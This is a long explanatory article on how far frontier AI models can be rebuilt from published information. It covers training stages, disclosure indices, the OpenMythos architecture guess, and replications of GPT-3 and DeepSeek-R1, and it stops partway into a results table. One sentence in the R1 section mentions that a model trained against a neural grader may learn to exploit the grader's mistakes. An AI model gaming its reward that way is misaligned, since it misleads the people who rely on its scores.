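# Rebuilding frontier AI models from public information, and how much of their capability is public knowledge

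## What a frontier model is made of, and what counts as public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks with computer tools. Their developers publish only part of how they made them, so it is unclear whether someone with enough money and chips could use published information to build a model as good as the best closed ones. It is also unclear how much of what these models know and can do came from public sources. People who disagree about these questions often mean different things by "rebuild" and "public".

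A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A program produces the model's output by combining the weights with the incoming text in a long series of multiplications and additions. The largest model in the K2-Horizon family, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, has about 379 billion weights in a file of 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight (K2 Team, 2026, *K2-Horizon*). Training sets the weights in stages that use different inputs.

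### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. According to the K2 Team, this stage gives a model most of its knowledge and general language ability, and uses most of the compute.

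Training a frontier model takes large amounts of text and many chips. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose main pretraining run used 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The model has roughly a trillion weights but uses 35 billion of them for each token. Researchers commonly estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training, as six times the weights used per token times the number of tokens. That gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this run. Developers differ on whether to train on text generated by language models. Microsoft AI kept such text out of its pretraining data as far as it could, while the K2 Team produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text and released the programs that made it.

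Many developers now insert a shorter stage, called mid-training, before post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised material such as code, mathematics and worked instructions, mixed with general text. The K2 Team trained K2-Horizon's largest model on about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage, and raised the length of text the model can handle at once from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

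Post-training turns the result into a useful assistant or agent. Part of it is imitation: the developer collects demonstrations of good answers and trains the model to predict those. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Microsoft AI's version works as follows. For each problem the model produces up to 128 answers, and a checker gives each one a reward R. The program then computes an advantage for each answer,

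A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. Suppose 32 of the 128 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. A problem that every attempt solves, or that none does, gives the program nothing to compare, so Microsoft AI discards problems that are nearly always or nearly never solved. In January 2026 the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, argued that major gains in capability were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning.

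This stage uses far less text than pretraining, but it needs practice tasks with checkable answers, which take work to make. Microsoft AI built its programming tasks from public material, but had to sort through a lot of it. It started with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) on GitHub and filtered them down to 4.87 million that came with a report of the problem to fix. An AI agent then tried to assemble a working copy of each program, and automatic checks removed tasks whose tests gave the same result with or without a correct fix. This left 265,617 tasks, about one in eighteen of the filtered candidates. For qualities that no test can check, such as helpfulness, Microsoft AI collected ratings from human annotators at several vendors and trained a second model to predict them.

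The remaining inputs are methods, which a paper can state, like the formula above, and engineering know-how, which is closer to experience with what goes wrong. Near step 199,555 of one pretraining phase, the K2 Team saw the loss jump from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from the nearest saved copy did not help, because the loss spiked again at almost the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. The run got past that point only after a rewind of about 3,500 steps, and it hit new trouble a few hundred steps later. Engineers and automatic monitors made 40 such deeper rewinds during pretraining. Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of training text and found that the one that looked better for science in small models did worse than the other in large models, midway through runs of about 20 trillion tokens each.

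Both developers have published these lessons. A private technique is a useful method or lesson that a developer keeps to itself. The price of a final run leaves out what the developer spent learning such methods and lessons. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The paper notes that this is mostly the time needed to apply the team's best recipe, without any substantial new research.

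### What it means to reconstruct a model

The most literal way to reproduce a model is to copy its weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model without understanding how the developer made it. If the developer has not released the weights, copying them requires a leak or theft.

Repeating the training run is much harder. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the final weights depend jointly on the training code, data, settings, random numbers, software versions and hardware. Even the order of additions matters, because computers round as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Exact repetition is possible in principle. Microsoft AI forces its chips to add in a fixed order, which makes them somewhat slower, and says that two pretraining runs on the same hardware with the same settings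 then produce models that are identical down to the last bit. But an outsider could not use this to recreate MAI-Thinking-1, because Microsoft AI does not disclose its full list of datasets. The K2-Horizon release is much fuller, but it still falls a little short of allowing an exact repeat. It includes the pretraining data, but for the later stages it provides programs that regenerate the data, and their output is unlikely to match the original word for word.

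Functional reconstruction means building a new model that performs about as well as an existing one, without needing the same weights. Olmo 3 is an example at modest size. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3 32B but not its training data. Ettinger and colleagues built a model of the same size from data they assembled and published themselves, using about a sixth as many training tokens. How well their model matches Qwen depends a good deal on the test. A later version scored 78.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, where Qwen scored 70.9. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 57.5 to Qwen's 67.3.

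The debate over rebuilding frontier models is mostly about functional reconstruction, because a competitor, a foreign government or a criminal wants what the model can do and does not need identical weights. Whether someone can copy the weights depends on security and has little to do with what the public knows. Repeating a training run exactly would be valuable for auditing, since outsiders could check that a model really came from the data its developer names, but failing to do so does not show that the capability is out of reach. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains definitions of open source, uses a similar standard. As Hatta recounts, its 2024 definition of open source AI requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected that this does not let anyone reproduce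 the original.

### What "public" can mean

Methods are public when a developer describes them in a paper or releases the code, even if the text the developer applied them to stays private.

Most text on the open web is publicly accessible, meaning that anyone can read it without payment or login. Much less of it is openly licensed, meaning that its licence or public-domain status lets anyone copy and reuse it, and most news stories and blog posts do not qualify. This is partly why developers who trained on web pages often cannot share the collection. Hatta also mentions other obstacles, namely personal information and laws that permit copying for data analysis but not redistribution. Some developers do release all their training data. For example, the developers of the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offer all its training datasets for download, with a list of versions and licences. However,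 a permissive licence on a dataset does not by itself settle the rights to each page in it.

Weights are public when anyone can download them. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, separates open-weight models from fully open models, whose developers also release the training data and code. K2-Horizon, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 are fully open. Outsiders can use closed models, such as Claude and GPT, only through the developer's service or licensed hosts. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle because Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all.

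*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) shows how much open-weight releases leave out. It checked 41 model releases against 24 items that a developer could disclose about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 items, and none met the requirements for training code or for information that would let others replicate the data. The 14 reproducible releases averaged 16.07. Some of that difference comes from how the paper sorted the releases, which was partly by whether code and data were available. No release met all 24 items, so "fully open" is also a matter of degree.

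Finally, a closed model's answers are public in the sense that they are for sale. A customer can buy millions of them and use them to train another model, a process called distillation.

Whether Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, counts as public depends on which of these standards one applies. When Kimi (2026) announced the model in July 2026, outsiders could use it only through the company's own apps and paid service, at $15 per million tokens of output. The announcement promised the weights by July 27. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company then published them, along with a technical report and parts of its software. Within weeks, the same model had gone from being available only as a service to being available as a download. The answer differs again if the standard is public training text, since Lambert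 groups the Kimi models with open-weight models rather than with those that come with data and code. He also reports that the licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass $20 million in revenue. Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 can treat it as public, but it is only partly public for someone who wants to make another from scratch. Moonshot also said at launch that K3 trailed the strongest closed models.

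### What "undisclosed knowledge" can mean

Claims that a model holds undisclosed information need the same care. The clearest case is private text in the training data. Microsoft AI bought datasets from outside providers under confidentiality terms, and cites privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons for not naming all of them. What a model learns from such text may be new to the public, but the text's owner already had it.

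Hidden knowledge is facts that researchers can read from a model's internal state but that the model does not reliably give in its answers. The facts themselves may be public, for example on Wikipedia. Hidden knowledge differs from refusal, where a model declines to state something it is able to state. Microsoft AI, for example, trains its model to decline harmful requests.

A model could also arrive at a finding that nobody has published by combining public papers that no person had combined. Kimi's announcement has a possible small example. The company says that K3, while reproducing a known set of relations in astrophysics, worked through more than 20 papers and identified inconsistencies in published formulas. If nobody had reported those errors before, the result was new although every source was public. Evidence about one kind of non-public knowledge therefore can't be used to draw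 conclusions about another. For example, a passage copied from a private contract would prove that private text was in the training data, but it would not show whether the model can discover anything.

### Why it matters for policy

If published information is enough to build a frontier model, a developer gains little time by keeping its methods secret, and export controls on chips matter more because compute is then the main thing a rival lacks. If much of a model's capability depends on private techniques, protecting them matters more. Rules on open release are a related issue, since a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) includes Lambert's warning that vague federal oversight could end in a ban on frontier open models, and a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues on marginal risk, the danger a model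 adds to what already exists. Marginal risk is also the right test for the claim that restricting a model is pointless because everything in it is already public. Even if all the training data were on the open web, a model might still help someone do in an afternoon what would take them months in a library. The relevant measure is therefore uplift, or how much better people do a task with the model's help than with other sources alone.

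## What developers publish about their methods and what they hold back

Anyone who wants to build a functional reconstruction of a frontier model has to start from what the leading developers have published. They published a good deal in 2020. In its paper on GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, OpenAI described the architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights fill in) and the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers and the size of each adjustment to the weights). Most developers of comparable models did the same over the next two years. Publishing made their results easier for other researchers to check and helped them attract good researchers, who like outsiders to be able to see their work.

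From 2020 to 2022, developers usually published their methods but not the finished models. Five of nine GPT-3-like models from those years came without training code, and apparently none had downloadable weights until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all cited the risk of misuse as a reason for holding back, and they also had commercial reasons.

A researcher who examined those nine releases in 2022 expected developers to stop publishing the recipes too. The researcher gave a 70% chance that, in every later year, the three leading language-model developers would be more closed on average than in 2022. The researcher expected them to do this to keep a lead, protect commercial secrets, avoid regulators' attention and prevent misuse. The researcher also gave a 70% chance that, over the next five years, at least one developer would stay within about a year of the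 best models and deliberately spread the capability.

Both predictions have held up so far. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that several of the most resource-intensive models now come without training code, parameter counts (the number of weights), dataset sizes or training duration. A summary by Fudan University names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that withhold such details. It also says the report counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 80 came without training code and only 4 were fully open source. Most of the GPT-3-like models also lacked training code, so the larger change is that the leading companies now withhold basic facts such as a model's size. Meanwhile, companies such as Moonshot AI release the weights of models that come fairly close to the best closed ones.

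### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed measurement of what companies disclose is an index that researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses a particular thing about its flagship model or its practices. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model (data, compute, methods and cost), 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company polices that use. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, and gained 9.71 points on average by doing so.

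The mean score was 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives the 2025 score as 40. The researchers changed the test between those years. Of the 2025 indicators, 55 are new, 36 are revised, and 9 are unchanged. Some also became harder to satisfy. In 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

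The mean also fell because Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney entered the Index in 2025 with scores between 14 and 32. Among the nine companies in both editions, scores fell by an average of about six points, compared with 17 for the overall mean. Seven of the nine scores fell, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Even the six-point fall reflects stricter questions and less cooperation with the researchers, as well as greater secrecy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for their disclosures.

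Cases where a company stopped answering a question it had answered before are better evidence of a real decline in disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but in 2025 it gave neither number for its new model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

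The table shows total scores and the points for two groups of indicators that matter for rebuilding a model. "Compute" covers the amount of computation, the chips, duration, provider and energy use. "Model information" covers size, architecture, the other models it derives from, and the cost of running it.

| Company and model | Weights released | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) | Total (of 100) |
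|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Yes | 9 | 4 | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | No | 9 | 3 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 2 | 3 | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | 1 | 0 | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | No | 1 | 0 | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | 4 | 3 | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | 2 | 3 | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | 1 | 3 | 26 |
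| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Midjourney, V7 | No | 0 | 0 | 14 |

A company's total score is a poor guide to how much someone could learn about rebuilding its model. Anthropic outscores DeepSeek by 14 points, mostly because it discloses more about risks, usage and policies, but DeepSeek discloses far more about how it built its model. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for the final training run. Wan and colleagues note that the companies were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe took the most compute.

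The Index has only three indicators for training methods: the stages of training, the objective of each stage, and the training code. About half the companies disclosed their stages and objectives, fewer than in earlier editions, and only IBM released code that others could use to train the model. Anthropic appears to have scored zero on these indicators, because it earned at most three points for everything that went into the model, and all three came from the questions about data.

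The five companies that described their architecture in detail are the same five that released weights, which makes sense because nobody can run the weights without knowing the architecture. In 2020 outsiders learned an architecture from a paper about a model they could not download. Now they mostly learn architectures from downloads, and those of closed models stay hidden. A download reveals much less about how the developer trained the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, found that none of 16 notable open releases included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

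A developer can also lose a point and still publish useful information. Meta lost the point for hardware because it did not say how many chips it used for Llama 4. But it did say that training took 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, and an outsider can estimate the compute fairly well from that.

The Index also leaves out some of the best sources. It covers only companies, which excludes the fully open models from universities and non-profit institutes. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, though both publish a lot about some of their models, including Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1. A rebuilder can work from one good recipe even if most companies publish nothing, so the best-documented model near the frontier matters more than the average level of disclosure.

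The most complete disclosures in the Index concern much smaller models. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model, which has about 8 billion weights, at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for hyperparameter searches, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. An outsider who reads IBM's documents can skip some of the hyperparameter searches for a model of that size, but may have to search again at a hundred times the scale.

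The 2025 edition is still the newest. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported its results in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

### How much the withheld methods are worth

Companies say they withhold information because it is valuable. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that it keeps the information private to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. On compute, it said that the number of FLOP and parameters, combined with the architecture and a summary of the training data, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It added that the numbers could help attackers reverse-engineer the model.

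Training compute depends on the number of weights used per token and the number of training tokens, so anyone who knows two of these three figures can work out the third. A company that disclosed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 35 billion weights per token would also reveal that it trained on about 29 trillion tokens. A competitor could use this to see how the company balances model size against data, but would not learn which text the company chose or how it designed its practice tasks, which are harder to guess. Google's argument therefore shows that disclosure would help rivals somewhat, but not that Google has a technique they could not find for themselves.

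Companies may also have other reasons to stay quiet. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing training data, and that a company may see its spending on chips as an advantage worth concealing. The risk of a lawsuit is a reason to say little about data even if a company's methods are ordinary. IBM and Writer disclosed all the compute information the Index covers, which shows that a company can do so and stay in business, but they sell mainly to other businesses and have less of a technical lead to protect than Google.

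Rough estimates for the GPT-3 period suggest that withholding details does little to hinder a skilled, well-funded competitor. They come from the same researcher who forecast the growth of secrecy. Knowing GPT-3's hyperparameters saved a team that wanted to replicate it an estimated 8% of the total compute cost (90% range: 1% to 20%), or about $440,000. If OpenAI had also published its training code, the volunteer group EleutherAI might have finished its own, smaller model two months sooner, and Meta might have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner. Meta would have gained less because it already had engineers who could write such code.

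These are one person's guesses about a model whose main ideas were already public, so they are little help in judging a method that outsiders do not know exists. People disagree about how much the private techniques are worth mainly because they disagree about how hard such methods are to rediscover. If a competent team can find a good setting with a few dozen small training runs, keeping it secret does little more than make rivals pay for those runs. Keeping secret a method that took years of failed experiments to find could hold a rival back for much longer.

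Secrecy about compute makes it harder to tell how much private techniques contribute to a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains that when a developer reports no details, the group estimates training compute from the model's benchmark results. If a company had found a much more efficient way to train, its model would score higher than others with the same compute, and an estimate based on those scores would tend to overstate the compute used. Outsiders therefore have the weakest evidence about the models for which private techniques might matter most.

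### OpenMythos, a guess at a closed model's design

Some outsiders try to fill these gaps by guessing. TechBriefly's *OpenMythos project claims Claude Mythos is a recurrent depth transformer* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had released no technical paper on its closed model Claude Mythos and had said nothing official about its architecture. According to Dataconomy, the programmer Kye Gomez announced OpenMythos, a "theoretical reconstruction" of the model in code, on April 19. According to its disclaimer, the project relies only on public research and speculation and has no connection to Anthropic. Its references are eight papers, a blog post and seven posts on X.

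Most language models pass text once through a stack of dozens of layers, each with its own weights. OpenMythos proposes that Claude Mythos uses one block of layers many times. A few ordinary layers, called the prelude, first turn the text into a set of numbers, e. The repeated block then updates a second set of numbers, h, which holds the work so far:

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + Transformer(h(t), e)

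Here t counts the passes, A and B are learned, and "Transformer" stands for the usual layer calculations. Feeding e back in on every pass keeps the model from drifting from the original text. After up to 16 passes in the smallest version, or 64 in the largest, a few final layers called the coda produce the prediction. OpenMythos also splits part of the block into many small sub-networks, and each token uses only a few of them.

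This design is attractive because it does more processing with the same number of weights. OpenMythos cites a result in which a looped model with 770 million weights performed as well as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion trained on the same data. The extra passes still take time and computation.

Repetition can also make the numbers grow out of control. Suppose each pass multiplies the existing total by a and adds a fixed amount c. Starting from zero, after T passes the total is

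c × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)).

If a is between 0 and 1, this levels off at c / (1 − a). If a is greater than 1, it keeps growing. To prevent this growth, OpenMythos uses a method from Parcae, a published design for looped models. It calculates each entry of A as exp(−exp(x)), which is between 0 and 1 for any x that training produces.

The package contains code but no trained model. The download is about 42 kilobytes, while a billion weights at two bytes each would take 2 gigabytes. The code includes settings for models from 1 billion to 1 trillion weights, and a script for training a 3-billion-weight version on 30 billion tokens of public web text. MAI-Thinking-1's main pretraining run used a thousand times as much text.

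One independent user ran the 1-billion-weight version on a home computer, with random weights, after fixing a line that crashed on the machine's graphics chip. The entries of A started at 0.3679, the value the formula gives. The user then tracked the size of h, which was about 91 after the first pass. With A at 0.37, h levelled off at 144, matching the sum above. With A forced up to 2, h reached 23,232 after eight passes, close to the 23,205 the sum gives. In a small training test, versions without the limit on A stopped learning within 20 steps, while the version with the limit kept learning.

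Other features worked less well than the project's description suggests. OpenMythos says that a looped model can solve harder problems by running more passes than it used in training. In the version this user tried, requesting a seventeenth pass caused an error, because the code stores a separate small adjustment for each pass and had only 16. A feature meant to stop early on easy words saved no time, because the loop could end only when every position in the text was ready to stop, and an untrained model has not learned which words are easy.

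The tests show that the code follows the published mathematics. They are not evidence about Claude Mythos, because the user would have measured the same 144 whatever architecture Anthropic had chosen. OpenMythos's case that Claude Mythos uses a looped design rests on reports that the model handles new multi-step problems well but recalls facts less consistently. An ordinary model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning might behave the same way, so these reports are very weak evidence for looping. Even if someone trained the largest version of OpenMythos and it matched Claude Mythos on every test, this would show that looping can produce such a model, but Anthropic might still have used a different design.

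A builder attempting a functional reconstruction can use any architecture that works, even if it differs from the original, and open-weight models already provide several. A builder who knew the exact layers of Claude Mythos would still lack Anthropic's training text, its practice tasks and what its engineers learned from failed runs.

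## Attempts to rebuild GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1 from their papers

Several teams have tried to rebuild a leading model from its published description. Their attempts show how far a capable team can get with published information and what it has to find out for itself. The best-documented attempts concern two language models, GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and settings in May 2020 but did not release its weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, with a paper on how it trained the model, but did not release the training data or code.

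### GPT-3

Only two groups are known to have tried to replicate GPT-3. Meta more or less succeeded with OPT-175B in May 2022, about two years after OpenAI's paper, but the volunteers at EleutherAI failed. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3, though it does not seem to have been an attempt at a copy, and DeepMind published nothing about it until December 2021.

The researcher who examined the nine GPT-3-like models estimated what GPT-3 and OPT-175B took to make. The ranges are 90% intervals.

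| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute cost with experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the fall in cost came from hardware. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, which can do 125 trillion operations per second, and got about 21% of that in practice. Meta used A100 chips, which can do 312 trillion, and got about 47%. Each of Meta's chips therefore did roughly 147 trillion useful operations per second, 5.6 times the 26 trillion OpenAI got, and the two chips rented for similar prices by 2022. An imitator gets faster chips just by starting later. We can't tell from the second row of the table whether Meta needed fewer experiments than OpenAI, because the researcher derived both totals from the cost of the final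 run, using an assumed multiplier.

Like Meta, EleutherAI had the GPT-3 paper. It took its settings from that paper because it did not have the resources to search for good ones at the size it was training. But its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, used only about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and performed much worse. EleutherAI mainly lacked chips and working hours, since most of its contributors worked far less than full-time.

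OpenAI's published settings saved EleutherAI some compute and, by the same researcher's estimate, about two weeks (range: zero to six). The researcher also estimated that the lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed the project by about four weeks (one to ten). OpenAI's training code might have saved another two months (one to six), so withheld code and data delayed EleutherAI by about three months in total, in a project that ran for over a year. EleutherAI built its own public collection of text, the Pile, without any funding, and Meta later used part of it to train OPT-175B.

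It is doubtful that OPT-175B matched GPT-3. The researcher counted a model as a replication if it had the same architecture and scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B was about 2% worse on average across 14 tests, so it only just passed. In January 2023 the researcher added a correction saying that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. If so, the first public model to match GPT-3 took more than two years to appear, even though OpenAI had published the design and Meta had ample money to follow it. Claims about later replications also warrant caution, since most rest on fewer than 14 tests.

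### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI said little about how it trained o1. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition for high-school students, against 79.2% for o1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes its method clearly enough for a programmer to write a version of it. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights. Like Microsoft AI's, this reinforcement learning compares groups of answers to the same question. A short template has the model write its reasoning before its final answer. A program then scores each answer by fixed rules. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one,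 and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Answers also earn a reward for keeping the reasoning between the right markers.

DeepSeek calls the algorithm group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. When the program changes the weights, it tries to maximise, averaged over the group,

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) − β·D

Here A is the answer's advantage over the rest of its group, and r is the updated model's probability of giving the answer, divided by the model's probability of giving it when the answer was written. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain until the program collects new answers, which prevents large, sudden changes to the model. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

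DeepSeek used fixed rules for the rewards because a model trained against a neural grader may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage, but its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question. Its reasoning was hard to read, though, and mixed several languages.

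To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. First, it trained V3-Base on a few thousand long, readable solutions. Second, it ran the same reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward made the model slightly worse at the tasks but made its output easier to read. Third, it had the resulting model write many solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other general tasks, and trained a fresh copy of V3-Base on all 800,000. Finally, it ran another round of reinforcement learning, using rules to grade mathematics and code and trained models to grade helpfulness and harmlessness.

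DeepSeek's January paper did not include the values of ε and β, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the practice questions, the 800,000 examples or the cost. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many projects that then tried to supply these missing details.

### Repeating R1's training

R1's weights were public, so nobody had to rebuild the model to use it. The replicators wanted to learn how to train such a model themselves. Nearly all the projects that Zhang and colleagues list started from a much smaller pretrained model, most often one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, so they tested DeepSeek's post-training but not its pretraining.

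The cleanest comparison comes from *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. DeepSeek had reported that its own reinforcement learning took Qwen2.5-32B, a model anyone can download, to 47 points on AIME 2024. The ByteDance team applied plain GRPO to the same model and reached 30. It then added one change after another:

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
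|---|---|
| DeepSeek's run | 47 |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + allow larger increases in probability | 38 |
| + penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + drop questions that every attempt or no attempt solves | 50 |

The first change dealt with a flaw in the scoring. The program cut off any answer that ran past the maximum length and marked it wrong, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point, which gave the model misleading feedback. The team later replaced this rule with a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

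In the second change, the team raised the upper limit set by ε from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one alone. Under the old limit, a token to which the model gave a probability of 1% could rise to at most about 1.2% in one round, while a token at 90% could rise to certainty. The model therefore quickly narrowed to a few patterns and stopped producing unusual steps. Because the limit compounds over rounds, a token needs at least 22 rounds to climb from 1% to 50% under the old limit and at least 16 under the new one.

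Giving every token equal weight mattered because plain GRPO counts each answer equally. A token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth as much influence as one in a 1,000-token answer, so the training hardly discourages long stretches of gibberish. The last change, which Microsoft AI also makes, drops questions that give the program nothing to compare. It added eight points, more than any other change.

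The size of each step is uncertain because the team added the changes in one order, and another order could have credited them differently. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the one-point gain from equal weighting is about a third of a question. The overall rise from 30 to 50 is too large to explain by random variation, since the team averaged each score over 32 attempts at the test.

The ByteDance team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper. A later, longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists the settings for the Qwen run, which allows a partial check. DeepSeek collected 8,192 answers per round, 16 for each question, and split them into 16 batches. The ByteDance team had chosen the same arrangement, but its learning rate was half of DeepSeek's and its length limit was 20,480 tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 32,768. DeepSeek also replaced its reference copy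 with the newest model every 400 steps, so that the penalty for drifting did not hold the model near its starting point. To solve the same problem, the ByteDance team removed the penalty.

This suggests that some of the 17-point gap came from ordinary training settings that DeepSeek had not published. A higher length limit, for example, cuts off fewer answers, and cut-off answers were the first problem the ByteDance team had to solve. The team still closed the gap within two months of R1's release, so working out the missing details took a well-staffed laboratory weeks. It used half as many training steps as DeepSeek and published its code and its 17,000 practice questions.

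Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, attempted something broader with Open-R1. According to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the project planned to train small models on R1's answers, then repeat the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, and finally run all the stages together. For the first step, it published 220,000 mathematics problems, each with two to four solutions written by R1. Zhang and colleagues list an AIME 2024 score of 36.7 for a model with 7 billion weights trained on this set, compared with 55.5 for DeepSeek's own model of that size. Because this step needs R1 to write the solutions, it is little evidence of whether someone could have built R1 from the paper.

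Other projects demonstrated the basic effect with little money or code. Ji and colleagues mention TinyZero, in which Berkeley researchers spent less than $30 on computing and got a model with 3 billion weights to check and correct itself on arithmetic puzzles. They also mention a version of GRPO from Fudan University with 300 lines of core code. Neither comes close to R1's ability, but both show that the central algorithm is simple.

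### Which of the claimed gains held up

By spring 2025, many groups had reported large gains from R1-style training. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested a range of models trained this way, using the same software and chips for all of them. They ran each model ten times on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a similar competition, and three times on larger tests.

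A single test run can make an ordinary model look like a breakthrough, because scores vary for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model scores differently from run to run. Across 20 runs on small tests, the standard deviation of a single model's score was between 5 and 15 points. Running one model on a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

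The table compares scores on AIME 2024. The reported scores come from the surveys by Zhang and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues, and the rest come from the re-test. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

| Model | Training | Reported | Re-test | Starting model, re-test |
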